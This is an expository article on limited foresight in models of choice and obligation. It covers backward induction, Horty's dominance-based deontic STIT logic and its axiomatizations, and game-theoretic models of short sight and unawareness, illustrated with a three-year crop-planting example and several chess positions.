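# Limited foresight and the valuation of future outcomes in models of choice and obligation

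## What does it mean for an agent to have limited foresight?

An agent has limited foresight when it must choose before it can see everything that may follow from its choice. Standard theories of choice leave out this limit. They assign a number to each possible course of events, from the present to the end, and compare the numbers to determine which choice is optimal. Some theories of duty use the same comparison to determine which choice is obligatory. This comparison requires foreseeing every course of events through to its end, which chess players, firms, governments and people choosing a career cannot do. Economists have modelled such agents since the 1950s, and logicians and computer scientists have joined them more recently.

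### The tree of possible futures

Suppose, for example, that a grower has one field to use for three years. At the start of the first year, the grower plants either grain or an orchard. A year later, the grower makes one more choice, which settles the remaining two years. A grower who planted grain can repeat the crop or leave the field fallow, and one who planted an orchard can tend the trees or clear them. Each year brings a payment, and nothing depends on chance.

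| History | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Sum after two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, then repeat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Grain, then fallow | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Orchard, then tend | 0 | −1 | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Orchard, then clear | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Philosophers and logicians draw such a situation as a tree. Each node is a moment, a point at which agents may choose, and each complete path through the tree is a history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), the usual formal conditions are that an "earlier than" relation orders the moments, any two moments trace back to a common one, and each moment has only one past. Paths therefore divide towards the future and never rejoin. A cleared orchard and a harvested grain field may look the same from the road, but they belong to different moments because their pasts differ.

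The grower's tree has three moments of choice (the start, the spring after grain, and the spring after planting the orchard) and four histories. In this example, the value of a history, which economists call its utility, is the total of its payments. Planting grain keeps two histories open and rules out the other two. In logics of agency, such as the one in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019), the set of histories that an option keeps open is its choice cell.

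The standard way to solve a tree is backward induction: start at the last choices, find the best option at each, and carry its value back to the choice before. Write r(m, a) for the payment that option a brings between moment m and the next moment of choice, m′. Then

V(m) = max over a of [ r(m, a) + V(m′) ],

with V equal to zero at the end of a history. In the spring after grain, repeating brings 3 + 3 = 6 and fallow 0 + 5 = 5, so that moment has the value 6. In the spring after planting the orchard, tending brings −1 + 12 = 11 and clearing 2 + 0 = 2, so the value is 11. At the start, grain is worth 3 + 6 = 9 and the orchard 0 + 11 = 11. A grower who sees the whole tree plants the orchard and tends it.

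With only four histories, the grower could have read this off the last column of the table. The method is useful in trees where the agent cannot simply pick a history. Where chance moves, V is the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities; where an opponent with opposite interests moves, V is the lowest of those values. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Textbooks often trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found no backward induction in the German text. Zermelo had asked how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win, and argued from the fact that such a player need not repeat a position.

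A grower with limited foresight sees only part of the tree, which is called the grower's sight. With a horizon of one year, grain pays 3 and the orchard pays nothing. With a horizon of two years, the best grain history pays 6 and the best orchard history pays 2. In both cases the grower plants grain, does the same the next spring, and ends with 9, although 11 was available. The grower with the two-year horizon also wrongly forecasts the choice that would come next in an orchard. At the start, clearing the orchard looks better than tending it, by 2 to −1. A year later, with the third year in view, the same grower would prefer tending, by 11 to 2.

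### Risk, hidden facts, discounting and unawareness

A grower might also plant grain because of risk rather than limited foresight. Suppose a frost destroys the third-year fruit with probability 1/4. Tending the orchard is then worth 3/4 × 11 + 1/4 × (−1) = 8 on average, so grain, worth 9, is the better choice. (Grain becomes better once the probability of frost exceeds 1/6.) The risk adds branches to the tree, but the grower still sees every branch and knows its probability and payoff.

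Hidden information concerns the present. Suppose there is again a 1/4 chance of losing the fruit, this time because a disease may already be in the soil. The averages are the same as for frost, but a soil test could reveal the disease before planting. A grower who tests first can plant the orchard if the soil is sound, which yields 11, and grain if it is diseased, which yields 9. The average is then 10.5, so the test is worth up to 1.5.

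Chess shows that limited foresight differs from both uncertainty about chance events and ignorance of past moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that the game has no element of chance once the players have drawn for colours, and that it hides no past move from either side, unlike card games or the blindfold variant Kriegspiel. A chess player who is unsure what to move therefore has all the facts about the game so far and no chance events to consider, but cannot see the rest of the game tree. Liu (2016), in *Preference at First Sight*, makes the same distinction for a single decision-maker and leaves chance out of the model to isolate the effect of limited foresight.

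A player who cannot see the rest of the tree can still put probabilities on how it turns out, but this does not make limited foresight a form of risk. These probabilities express a guess about a calculation that nobody has carried out, whereas the odds of frost attach to branches the grower has already drawn. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, represents the guess as a single number at the point where the tree is cut off, an estimate of what the full calculation would have produced.

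A discounting grower takes the third year into account but gives it less weight. Suppose this grower multiplies second-year payments by a factor d below 1 and third-year payments by d². The tended orchard is then worth −d + 12d² and repeated grain 3 + 3d + 3d², so the grower prefers grain whenever d is below about 0.84. At d = 0.8, grain is worth 7.32 and the orchard 6.88. Raising the third-year payment distinguishes this grower from a short-sighted one. If the fruit brought 13 instead of 12, the orchard would be worth 7.52 and the discounting grower would switch to it, while a grower who counts only two years would still plant grain, however much the fruit brought.

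Limited foresight and impatience can be hard to tell apart in actual behaviour. At the American Economic Association's session *The Demand for Commitment Devices* (2018), economists described perfectly patient agents who estimate future payoffs by noisy but unbiased simulation and combine each estimate with their prior expectations. Such agents choose as if they discounted the future. In the model, they appear less impatient when they have more experience of the matter or more time to think, and more impatient when they are distracted.

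Finally, an agent may be unaware of some options or events. A grower who has never heard of tending an orchard sees grain histories worth 9 and 8 and an orchard history worth 2, and plants grain. The grower follows all of these histories to the end of the third year but misses the branch in which the orchard is tended. Grossi and Turrini (2012), in *Short Sight in Extensive Games*, note that players in earlier models of unawareness miss some branches but always see some endings of the game, whereas a short-sighted player may see no ending at all. They also prove that games with short sight form a special class of games with unaware players, so the mathematical distinction is less sharp than this contrast suggests.

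Models of unawareness usually assume that an analyst could list every possibility the agent has missed. Hammond also considers a harder case, that of inventions and other real novelties, for which nobody has such a list. In Hammond's example from the *Odyssey*, sailors who know nothing of the Sirens weigh a quick route home against a slow one, and their decision tree omits the danger that kills them.

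### Why full foresight is out of reach

The number of possible futures quickly becomes too large for an agent to consider them all. An agent with b options at each of n successive moments faces bⁿ histories, so choosing between two crops each year for thirty years produces more than a billion. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side then gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of forty such pairs gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one continuation per microsecond would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move, though Shannon gave the lower figure of over 10⁹⁰. Storing the right move for every position would be no more practical, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

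Faster computers have not made it possible to analyse chess completely. The tables of perfect play that Hammond cites cover positions with at most seven pieces, and a game begins with 32. Even the strongest programs, which beat every human player, analyse only a small proportion of the continuations in full. Shannon imagined that two players with unlimited intellects would survey the board, and then either one would resign at once or they would agree a draw.

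In 1955 Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* used the same difficulty to criticize economic theory. In the standard theory, a rational agent must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know either which outcome each option brings or how probable it is. Simon noted that this leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. Simon's own evidence was modest, consisting of introspection, common experience, and an experiment with two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, would be expected to give about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies, Simon needed to consider fewer than 100 of them.

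Simon proposed satisficing, in which an agent looks for an option that is good enough. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Hammond thinks an agent should instead settle for "good enough" when deciding how much of the tree to draw, and then choose the best option within the tree it has drawn. Grossi and Turrini's players and Liu's decision-maker are short-sighted, but they also choose the best option within what they can see.

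### What a model of limited foresight has to specify

Simon worked through the case of someone selling a house, who sets an acceptance price each day and sells if an offer exceeds it. The best price to set today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today. The seller can compute it by working backward from a final day on which the house is certain to sell, but needs the probability distribution of offers on every later day to do so. Simon suggested that a seller without this information will plan only a limited number of days ahead, assume a price at which the house would certainly sell at the end of that period, start with a high acceptance price, and adjust it as offers come in.

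These shortcuts correspond to what any model of limited foresight must specify: which part of the tree the agent sees, what value the agent gives to a position at the edge of that part, and how the view and the values change over time.

The value an agent assigns to a position at its horizon, or edge value, can matter as much as the horizon itself. The two-year grower plants grain because counting only two years gives every position at the end of the second year an edge value of zero. If the tended orchard had an edge value above 7 and the others stayed at zero, the same grower would plant the orchard, still looking only two years ahead. Simon recognized that computing an edge value exactly would require the agent to plan past its horizon, which it cannot do. Discounting helps somewhat because it reduces the effect of errors in edge values.

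Grossi and Turrini describe a chess position in which a player looks too few moves ahead and also misjudges the positions where its foresight ends. Black has a king and a pawn two squares from promotion, and White has a king and two pawns. Black looks two moves ahead, judges positions by material, and pushes the pawn to get a queen. White's king steps up, Black has no legal move except to make the queen, and White gives checkmate with a pawn. Black would have seen the mate by looking further ahead, and might have avoided it without looking further by using a better measure than material.

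In the simplest account of how foresight changes over time, the horizon moves with the agent, as when the third year comes into the grower's view once the first has passed. Hammond describes a fuller cycle. After each decision, the agent removes the branches it can no longer reach, uses the attention this frees to enrich the rest of the tree, and then chooses again. Skipping the enrichment can lead to serious mistakes. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, lost a game to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a mate in one. Kramnik said he had calculated the line at move 29 and rechecked it after every move until the blunder at move 34. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on an old model of the game and failed to revise it.

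Obligations may need the same revision. If an agent's obligations depend on the values of histories, they can change when what it foresees changes, or when the values at the limit of its foresight change.

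## How do logics of agency turn the value of futures into obligations?

Logics of agency describe what an agent can bring about at a moment in a branching tree, and deontic logics, the logics of obligation and permission, describe what the agent ought to bring about. John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) combines the two and derives an agent's obligations at a moment from the values of the histories that pass through that moment. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, call Horty's theory the most extensively studied deontic logic of its family.

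### Acting in a branching tree

Horty started from stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), whose standard account is Belnap, Perloff and Xu's *Facing the Future* (2001). For each agent and moment, a stit model divides the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping choice cells. The agent chooses a cell but cannot choose a particular history within it. The agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history in the chosen cell.

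The grower starts with two cells, grain and orchard, each containing two histories. A grower who plants grain sees to it that the field has no trees this year. The grower does not yet see to it that the field will lie fallow next year, because the grower plants grain again in one of the two remaining histories.

Stit models also require that no agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided. The two grain histories do not divide until the second spring, so they must share a cell at the start. A grower may already intend to leave the field fallow, but cannot choose to do so until the second spring.

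When several agents choose at the same moment, their choices must be independent, meaning that any combination of cells, one for each agent, has at least one history in common. If a neighbour decides whether to keep bees while the grower decides what to plant, the tree must contain a history for each of the four combinations. When two people reach for the last chair, a stit model therefore cannot give both of them an option that secures it, because the two options would have no history in common.

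To secure an outcome, an agent must guarantee it. Paul McNamara's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* gives the case of someone who aims a gun, pulls the trigger and hits the victim. If a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, the victim escapes on some history in the same cell, and the logic implies that the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara thought this "smacks of getting away with murder". Obligations in Horty's theory likewise concern only what an agent can guarantee.

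### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Horty assigns each history a real number as its value, which stays the same from moment to moment. The simplest way to get obligations from these values is to say that it ought to be that A if A is true on all the best histories still possible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had proposed in 1964 that an agent ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that the agent does it. Together these definitions give a complete theory of obligation, but Horty rejected it because of an example involving a gamble.

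An agent has five dollars and can gamble them or keep them, and only the money matters. Gambling leaves the agent with either ten dollars or nothing, while refraining leaves five. The agent gambles and wins on the best history, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. On Chisholm's proposal, it follows that the agent ought to gamble. As Bartha (2002) remarked in a review of Horty's book, it is doubly strange that this follows whatever the odds.

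The proposal also misses obligations. *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the EASSS summer school on agent systems, gives a second version of the gamble in which a winner only gets the stake back. Gambling then leads to five dollars or nothing, and refraining leads to five for certain. The agent would be wise to refrain, but the best histories, those worth 5, include one on which the agent gambles and wins, so the proposal yields no obligation to refrain.

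Adding the requirement that the agent must be able to secure the result does not help either. In another of Horty's examples, Karen offers $10,000, all she has to spend, for a horse priced at $15,000. In the best history, the owner accepts, so it ought to be that Karen ends up $10,000 poorer. Karen could ensure this by throwing the money away, but nobody would say she ought to do that.

### The dominance ordering

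Horty's solution is to rank the agent's options instead of looking for the best history. Because an option is a set of histories, it usually comes with several values, and the ranking has to compare sets. For two sets of histories X and Y,

X ≤ Y if every value in X is at most every value in Y.

Y is strictly better than X, written X < Y, if X ≤ Y holds and Y ≤ X does not. In the original gamble, gambling has the values {10, 0} and refraining has the value {5}. Neither set is below the other, because 10 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 0. If a winner only gets the stake back, gambling has the values {5, 0}, and refraining is strictly better.

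This comparison is too crude when other agents are involved. Suppose a host decides whether to run a generous or a mean round while the player decides whether to gamble, and the player ends with the following sums.

| | Generous round | Mean round |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 12 | 6 |
| Refrain | 8 | 5 |

The sets {12, 6} and {8, 5} overlap, so neither is below the other. But the player does better by gambling whichever round the host runs, and cannot influence the host. Horty therefore compares options separately for each state, where a state is a joint choice by all the other agents. Independence ensures that every option shares at least one history with every state, so there is always something to compare. Write K ∩ S for the histories that remain if the agent takes option K and the others choose state S. Then

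K′ weakly dominates K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every state S,

and K′ strictly dominates K if, in addition, K does not weakly dominate K′. Gambling strictly dominates refraining in the table, since 8 < 12 and 5 < 6. An option is optimal if no other option strictly dominates it.

With finitely many options, the dominance ought is then easy to define: an agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal option guarantees A. This definition breaks down when the options have no best member. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, used the case of a single agent who picks a natural number and receives that number as the value. Every number loses to a larger one, so no option is optimal, and "every optimal option guarantees A" is true of any A at all. Horty's general definition avoids this. An agent ought to see to it that A if, for every option K that does not guarantee A, there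 is an option K′ such that

1. K′ strictly dominates K;
2. K′ guarantees A;
3. every option that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A.

Murakami's agent ought to pick a number above 2, because 3 is better than every smaller number and every number better than 3 is also above 2. The agent has no obligation to pick an even number. For any odd number, some even number is better, but the next odd number is better still, so the third condition, that every better choice must also be even, fails.

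### When the values yield an obligation

The following results hold for a gamble in which refraining leaves five dollars.

| If the agent gambles and wins | If the agent gambles and loses | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | None either way |
| 5 | 0 | To refrain |
| 10 | 5 | To gamble |

In the first row both options are optimal, so the agent may do either. The result would be the same if the prize were a million dollars, or if the chance of winning were 99 per cent, which would make gambling for ten dollars worth $9.90 on average. McNamara reports that Horty left out probabilities deliberately because probabilities of outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when they depend on what other agents choose. The obligations that remain do not depend on the odds, because if one option dominates another, its expected value is at least as high for any probabilities of the others'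 choices.

Dominance, however, produces few obligations. McNamara considers someone who is obliged to be somewhere and must drive to get there. At each junction another driver could run the lights and cause a fatal crash. Going is better than staying at home if everyone else drives carefully, but worse if somebody does not. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, and the theory yields no obligation to keep the appointment. McNamara concludes that people acting under ordinary uncertainty must rely on more than dominance, or on something else altogether. The objection shows that the theory leaves out a great many real obligations, not that any obligation it does produce is mistaken.

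The definition of a state also matters. Horty's states consist only of other agents' choices. If a coin decides between the generous and the mean round, there is only one state, so the player has to compare {12, 6} with {8, 5}. The obligation to gamble then disappears, although the payoffs are unchanged. Modelling the coin as another agent restores the obligation.

The grower's own later choices have the same effect as the coin. At the start, the values are {9, 8} for grain and {11, 2} for the orchard. Neither option dominates the other, so the grower has no obligation to plant the orchard, even with the whole decision tree in view. Backward induction favours the orchard by 11 to 9 because it assumes that the grower will tend the trees, while the dominance ordering also counts the possibility of clearing them. One year later, a grower with an orchard ought to tend it (11 against 2), and a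 grower with a grain field ought to repeat the crop (9 against 8). Horty's final chapter sketches an extension to whole sequences of choices.

Bartha objected to using a single value that every agent shares. If the bookmaker's winnings count as much as the gambler's, all outcomes of the gamble are equally good and the example fails. Bartha proposed letting values vary between agents, which would also allow for conflicts between individual and collective welfare.

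### Axioms for the dominance ought

Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, worked out which general principles follow from the dominance ought. Murakami simplified Horty's models to a single moment, with a set of possible worlds, a division of that set into cells for each agent, and a value for each world. Write □A for "A is settled", meaning that A holds on every history through the moment, and ◇A for "A holds on some history". Write [i]A for "agent i sees to it that A" and OᵢA for "agent i ought to see to it that A". The characteristic principles for obligation, in the form in which van Berkel and Lyon later adopted them, include:

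- OᵢA → ◇[i]A. Whatever an agent ought to secure, it can secure.
- □A → OᵢA. Whatever is settled is, trivially, obligatory.
- ◇OᵢA → □OᵢA. An agent's obligations at a moment do not depend on which option it goes on to take.
- □([i]A → [i]B) → (OᵢA → OᵢB). If securing A always secures B, an obligation to secure A brings with it an obligation to secure B.

Together with independence, the first principle rules out conflicts between different agents' obligations. If one agent ought to secure A and another ought to secure its opposite, the first principle implies that each can do so. Independence then implies that they can do so at the same time, which is impossible. Many logicians therefore prefer a "deliberative" ought, which also requires that A is not settled, so that the agent could have failed to secure it.

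The last principle reintroduces Ross's paradox. Posting a letter ensures that one posts it or burns it, so an agent who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it. Murakami concluded that Horty's logic does not differ essentially from the standard deontic logic it was meant to improve on.

Murakami proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all the models follows from them, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given formula follows. The proof also shows that the logic depends little on the values, since every consistent formula is true in some finite model whose only values are 0 and 1, and the axioms stay the same if each agent has its own values. Bartha's proposal would therefore change which obligations hold in a particular tree without changing the general laws. If all three outcomes of the original gamble had the value 1, the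 agent would have the same obligations as with 10, 0 and 5, so the formulas do not distinguish a risky choice from one in which all the outcomes are equally good.

Murakami's 2007 slides also describe an application by Arkoudas and colleagues, who put Horty's logic into a program that checks proofs. In their example, one robot looks after a patient on life support who should gradually recover, and another looks after a patient who needs costly medication for extreme pain. The designers ranked the four joint outcomes beforehand, and in the best one the first robot keeps the life support on and the second delivers the medication. The program could prove that this outcome follows when a common-sense code of ethics governs both robots, but not when that code governs only the second robot, or when a harsh utilitarian code governs the first robot or both.

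### Obligations over time

Murakami's models cover a single moment, so they cannot represent how an obligation today relates to one tomorrow. Van Berkel and Lyon's 2019 logic, TDS, adds operators for "always in the future" and "always in the past". It combines Murakami's principles with an earlier temporal stit logic by Emiliano Lorini.

The models of TDS, which van Berkel and Lyon call neutral frames, contain no values. They consist of worlds, each of which represents a moment as it lies on one particular history. One relation groups the worlds into moments, and further relations divide each moment into choice cells and put the moments in order of time. For each agent, the frame also marks some worlds at each moment as ideal. An agent ought to see to it that A if A is true at all of them. The marking has to meet four conditions:

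- the ideal worlds lie at the moment in question, not before or after it;
- at least one of the agent's options consists entirely of ideal worlds;
- the same worlds are ideal from every point of view within the moment;
- no option mixes ideal worlds with others.

Van Berkel and Lyon first proved that the formulas derivable in TDS are exactly those true in all neutral frames. They then replaced the marking with a number for each world, defined obligation by Horty's general rule, and proved that exactly the same formulas are valid. The harder half of this proof turns a neutral model into one with values. The numbers must match the marking, and one way to do this is to give 1 to the worlds that are ideal for every agent at a moment and 0 to the rest. The outcome is then worth 1 if every agent chooses an ideal option and 0 otherwise. Ideal options therefore dominate the rest, and each agent has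 the same obligations as before.

This result means that the laws of obligation do not depend on where the values come from, so a modeller can use the logic without deciding whether the values measure welfare, money or something else, or how far into the future they reach. In 2024, Lyon and van Berkel used this result to leave values out altogether. They returned to single moments and built a procedure that either proves a formula or produces a model in which it is false. An agent could use the procedure to check what its duties are, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil them all. Lyon and van Berkel had left open in 2019 whether any such procedure exists for TDS itself.

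Because the logic is neutral, it cannot determine which options are ideal. Whoever builds the model has to mark them, and marking them correctly takes as much foresight as assigning numerical values. The axioms also don't link an agent's obligations at one moment to its obligations at another. Horty attaches values to whole histories, but van Berkel and Lyon attach them to worlds, so in their models one history can rank above another today and below it tomorrow. They made this change because fixing values of 0 and 1 to whole histories can leave an agent with no duty that it could break later on.

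### The fixed value of a complete history

In Horty's theory, each value belongs to a complete history, so the ranking of two histories never changes. This is convenient for the theorist, who can compare all the histories from outside the tree, but an agent inside the tree has to choose while most of each history still lies ahead. Horty's definition takes no account of what the agent knows, although Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, and others have since added knowledge to such models.

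A grower who sees only two years ahead cannot calculate the values that Horty's definition requires, because they include third-year payments. In TDS, every moment has a later one, so a history has no last moment from which to add up its value. Van Berkel and Lyon suggested that future work let the values change over time, since natural agents have only limited foresight of them.

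## How can a model represent an agent that sees only part of the future?

Grossi and Turrini extended the standard game tree to specify what a player can see from each position and how the player ranks positions where the outcome is still open. In their games with short sight, players take turns and know all previous moves.

### Sight and priorities

A position is a finite sequence of moves from the start of the game. A sight function s assigns to each position h at which someone has to move a set s(h) of positions that can follow it. This set must be

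- finite and not empty;
- closed under prefixes, meaning that if it contains a position, it also contains every position on the way there.

The positions in s(h) form a smaller tree, the visible part of the game. Its edge consists of the positions that have no visible successor. The definition leaves open how far a player sees and in which direction. One player might see everything up to three moves ahead, while another sees far along a single line of play and nothing else. Edge positions can therefore be different numbers of moves away. *Strategic Reasoning in Extensive Games with Short Sight* (Liu, 2013) includes a tic-tac-toe example with four edge positions, two of them one move away and the others two moves away. The definition also allows players to lose sight of a position they saw a move earlier.

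A player who cannot see any end of the game still has to compare the furthest positions they can see. Grossi and Turrini assume that each player judges positions by a fixed priority sequence, which is a finite list of properties in strict order of importance. To compare two positions, the player goes down the list to the first property that only one of them has. The position with that property is better. If they agree on every property, they are equally good. A list of n properties sorts positions into at most 2ⁿ grades, however many positions the game contains.

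A simple list for Black in chess might be "White is in checkmate", then "the game is a draw", then "Black is ahead in material". Three properties allow eight combinations, but no position can be both a checkmate and a draw, so there are six grades. In the best grade, White is in checkmate and Black is also ahead in material. A list can also express criteria that count for more together than separately. If control of the centre and an exposed enemy king together outweigh a loss of material, but neither does alone, the player can list "both advantages" above material and "at least one of them" below it.

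### Solving the visible part

To choose a move, the player treats the visible part of the game as if it were the whole game. The positions at its edge are treated as final outcomes, and the priority sequences rank them. Backward induction then produces a plan for every player, but the player to move carries out only the first step. The next player repeats the process from the new position.

A sight-compatible equilibrium is a full set of strategies, one for each player, in which every move at every position is the first move of a backward-induction solution of the part visible from there. This includes positions that the players never reach. For a finite game, the following procedure finds the course of play:

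1. Begin at the starting position.
2. Solve the visible part by backward induction and make the first move of the solution.
3. If the game is over, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 from the new position.

Grossi and Turrini proved that every game with short sight has such an equilibrium, even if the game can go on for ever. Ordinary backward induction starts from the last moves, so it can't be used in an endless game. But the part of the game a player can see is finite by definition, so backward induction can start from its edge. Solving the visible part at each position and collecting the first moves gives the equilibrium. Similarly, Murakami's number-picking agent has no best option when it sees all the numbers, but picks the largest if it sees only finitely many. There is no guarantee in the theorem that a solution of this kind is a good one.

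The procedure also takes fairly little computation. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2015) showed that the time needed to compute the solution is polynomial in the number of positions in the tree. Chess has far too many positions to solve the whole game this way, but a player only has to solve the visible part before each move.

In Grossi and Turrini's chess example, Black pushes a pawn to win material and is mated. White has a king on g5 and pawns on e6 and f7, and Black has a king on f8 and a pawn on h3. Suppose Black considers only a few lines, each three single moves long (Black's move, White's reply, and Black's next move). In these lines, pushing the pawn to h2 leads to a new queen on h1, while moving the king to g7 or e7 wins nothing. But after the push, White moves its king to f6, which forces Black to promote the pawn at once, and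 White then mates by playing the pawn to e7.

Black's list of priorities above contains nothing about Black's own king. When White gives mate, Black has a queen against two pawns, so the list puts this lost game in the same grade as one in which Black is a queen ahead and still playing. Black would therefore have no reason to avoid the mate even after seeing it. Putting "Black is not in checkmate" at the top of the list would fix this, but Black would still have to look one move further to benefit.

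When solving the visible part of the game, each player assumes that its opponents see what it sees and choose rationally within that view. Grossi and Turrini call this assumption conservative, or safe, depending on the circumstances, because the player never counts on an opponent to overlook something. But it doesn't protect the player against an opponent who sees further. In the chess example, White looks three single moves ahead, as Black did, but finds the mate because its turn comes one move later and so its view ends one move later. Later models, including one by Turrini and Rampal's in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, let players form beliefs about how much their opponents see.

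### The grower with three different horizons

The grower has no opponents, so backward induction reduces to choosing the best visible edge position and taking the first step towards it. Suppose the grower ranks positions by the money received so far. This ranking is a priority sequence whose first property is "at least 11 received", followed by "at least 9 received", and so on. The brackets below show the best visible sum for each option, in the order of the column heading.

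| Horizon | At the start (grain, orchard) | Next spring, after grain (repeat, fallow) | Next spring, after orchard (tend, clear) | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Grain (3, 0) | Repeat (6, 3) | Clear (−1, 2) | 9 |
| Two years | Grain (6, 2) | Repeat (9, 8) | Tend (11, 2) | 9 |
| Three years | Orchard (9, 11) | Repeat (9, 8) | Tend (11, 2) | 11 |

The growers with one-year and two-year horizons act identically but have different strategies. If each inherited a young orchard in the second spring, the grower with the one-year horizon would clear it and the other would tend it.

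A different priority sequence can make up for a short horizon. Suppose the grower ranks "the field has living trees" above any sum of money. With a horizon of one year, this grower plants the orchard, tends it because clearing would remove the trees, and ends with 11. But the same grower would also plant and tend an orchard that never bore fruit.

Backward induction on the whole tree also ranks every position, giving each one the rank of the end that best play from it leads to. An agent who always moves to the best position in that ranking is certain to reach the best end. Grossi and Turrini point out that an agent who follows a priority sequence may not reach it.

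### Preference-sight trees

Liu studied the single-agent case more closely, using a model Liu calls a preference-sight tree. An outside observer sees the whole tree and ranks all its positions, including unfinished ones. Liu calls this complete ranking the objective preference. The agent sees only part of the tree and forms a subjective preference over that part.

The agent works out its subjective preference from the edge backwards. Edge positions keep their objective values. Every earlier position in view then takes the highest value among its visible successors:

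v(h′) = the objective value of h′, if h′ is at the edge;
v(h′) = max over visible next moves a of v(h′ followed by a), otherwise.

The value of an earlier position depends on the best edge position that the agent can still reach from it. The earlier position's own objective value does not count, because the agent will not stop there.

If objective value is the money received so far, the grain position after one year has the value 3 and the orchard position 0. At the start, a grower with a two-year horizon recalculates these values as 6 and 2. With a three-year horizon, they become 9 and 11, which reverses their order. Recalculated values also change as the agent moves. For the two-year grower, the orchard position is worth 2 at the start but 11 once the grower reaches it the following spring. The objective ranking is the same, but the grower's horizon now ends a year later.

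Liu requires sight to be closed under prefixes, as Grossi and Turrini do, and calls this condition downward closure. Liu also requires sight to be non-forgetting, which means that if the agent sees a position from h, it still sees that position after taking any step from h towards it. A horizon that moves with the agent meets both conditions. If at planting time a grower thinks of tending the orchard, but by spring has forgotten this option, the grower's sight violates the second condition.

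Because preferences depend on the agent's viewpoint, a short-sighted agent's best moves also need a different logical description. Logicians can describe ordinary backward induction as a relation that holds between two positions, y and z, when the best move from y leads to z. Liu's version adds a third position, x, and holds when the best move at y, as seen from x, leads to z. Liu also builds on logics in which an agent discards some possibilities and reasons about the rest. Normally, discarding possibilities doesn't change basic facts about the remaining ones. In Liu's logic, however, cutting the tree down to its visible part can reverse the agent's preference between two remaining positions.

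*A Logical Characterization of Extensive Games with Short Sight* (2016) gives a complete set of axioms for a more general version of these games. *A Logic of Sights* gives a complete set for any system in which an agent reasons only about the part it is aware of. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a formula of this logic holds in a given system.

### When short-sighted choice is optimal

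Liu showed that agreement between a short-sighted agent's subjective and objective preferences is neither sufficient nor necessary for the agent to choose well. An agent who sees only one option at each step cannot rank options wrongly, but may never see the best one. The three-year grower ranks the orchard position above the grain position, although the orchard position has the lower objective value, and this misranking leads the grower to choose correctly.

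What matters is the agent's first move from each position. Call a history best if no other history has a higher value. Short-sighted choice can lead to every best history, and to no others, if and only if the following holds at every position on a best history before its end:

the first moves towards the top-ranked edge positions are exactly the moves that keep a best history possible.

The agent starts on a best history. If the condition holds, each of its moves keeps a best history within reach, so it ends on one. It can also follow any of the best histories, since it may choose every move along them. If the condition fails at some position on a best history and short-sighted choice never leads the agent to that position, the agent misses that history. If the agent can reach the position, it either may make a move that rules out every best history or will reject a move that one of them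 requires.

Liu's condition has two parts. First, the next step along a best history must be visible from each position on that history. Second, any edge position on a best history must be top-ranked, and it may tie only with positions that also lead to best histories. The two-year grower fails the second part, because the tended orchard has a value of −1 at the edge and repeated grain has a value of 6.

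These two parts do not quite match the condition on first moves. Suppose the two-year grower at first thinks an orchard can only be cleared, not tended. The grower sees that planting an orchard is possible, and the best history passes through no edge position visible from the start, so both parts hold. The grower still plants grain, because grain looks worth 6 and the orchard only 2. The second part can also fail when the agent chooses well. If clearing were worth 7 in the second year instead of 2, the two-year grower would plant an orchard intending to clear it. The following spring, able to foresee the fruit, the grower would tend the orchard instead, because tending is worth 11 and clearing 7. This grower follows the best history even though the tended orchard ranked last among the edge positions at the start.

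Only the outside observer can check whether the condition holds, because checking it requires knowing which histories are best. Seeing more also does not necessarily bring the agent closer to meeting the condition. In an example from Liu, an agent sees more and ends up with a worse outcome.

### Games with awareness

Game theorists had already modelled players who do not know the whole game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives a small example. Player A can go down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which gives player B the move. B can then go down, for 2 to A and 3 to B, or across, for 0 to A and 2 to B. B prefers down, so if A sees the whole game, A goes across and gets 2. If A does not know that B can go down, A expects to get 0 by going across, and so goes down instead.

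If A had a horizon of one move, it would see both of its own options but not how the game could end after it goes across. Its choice would then depend on whether it values that unfinished position at more than 1.

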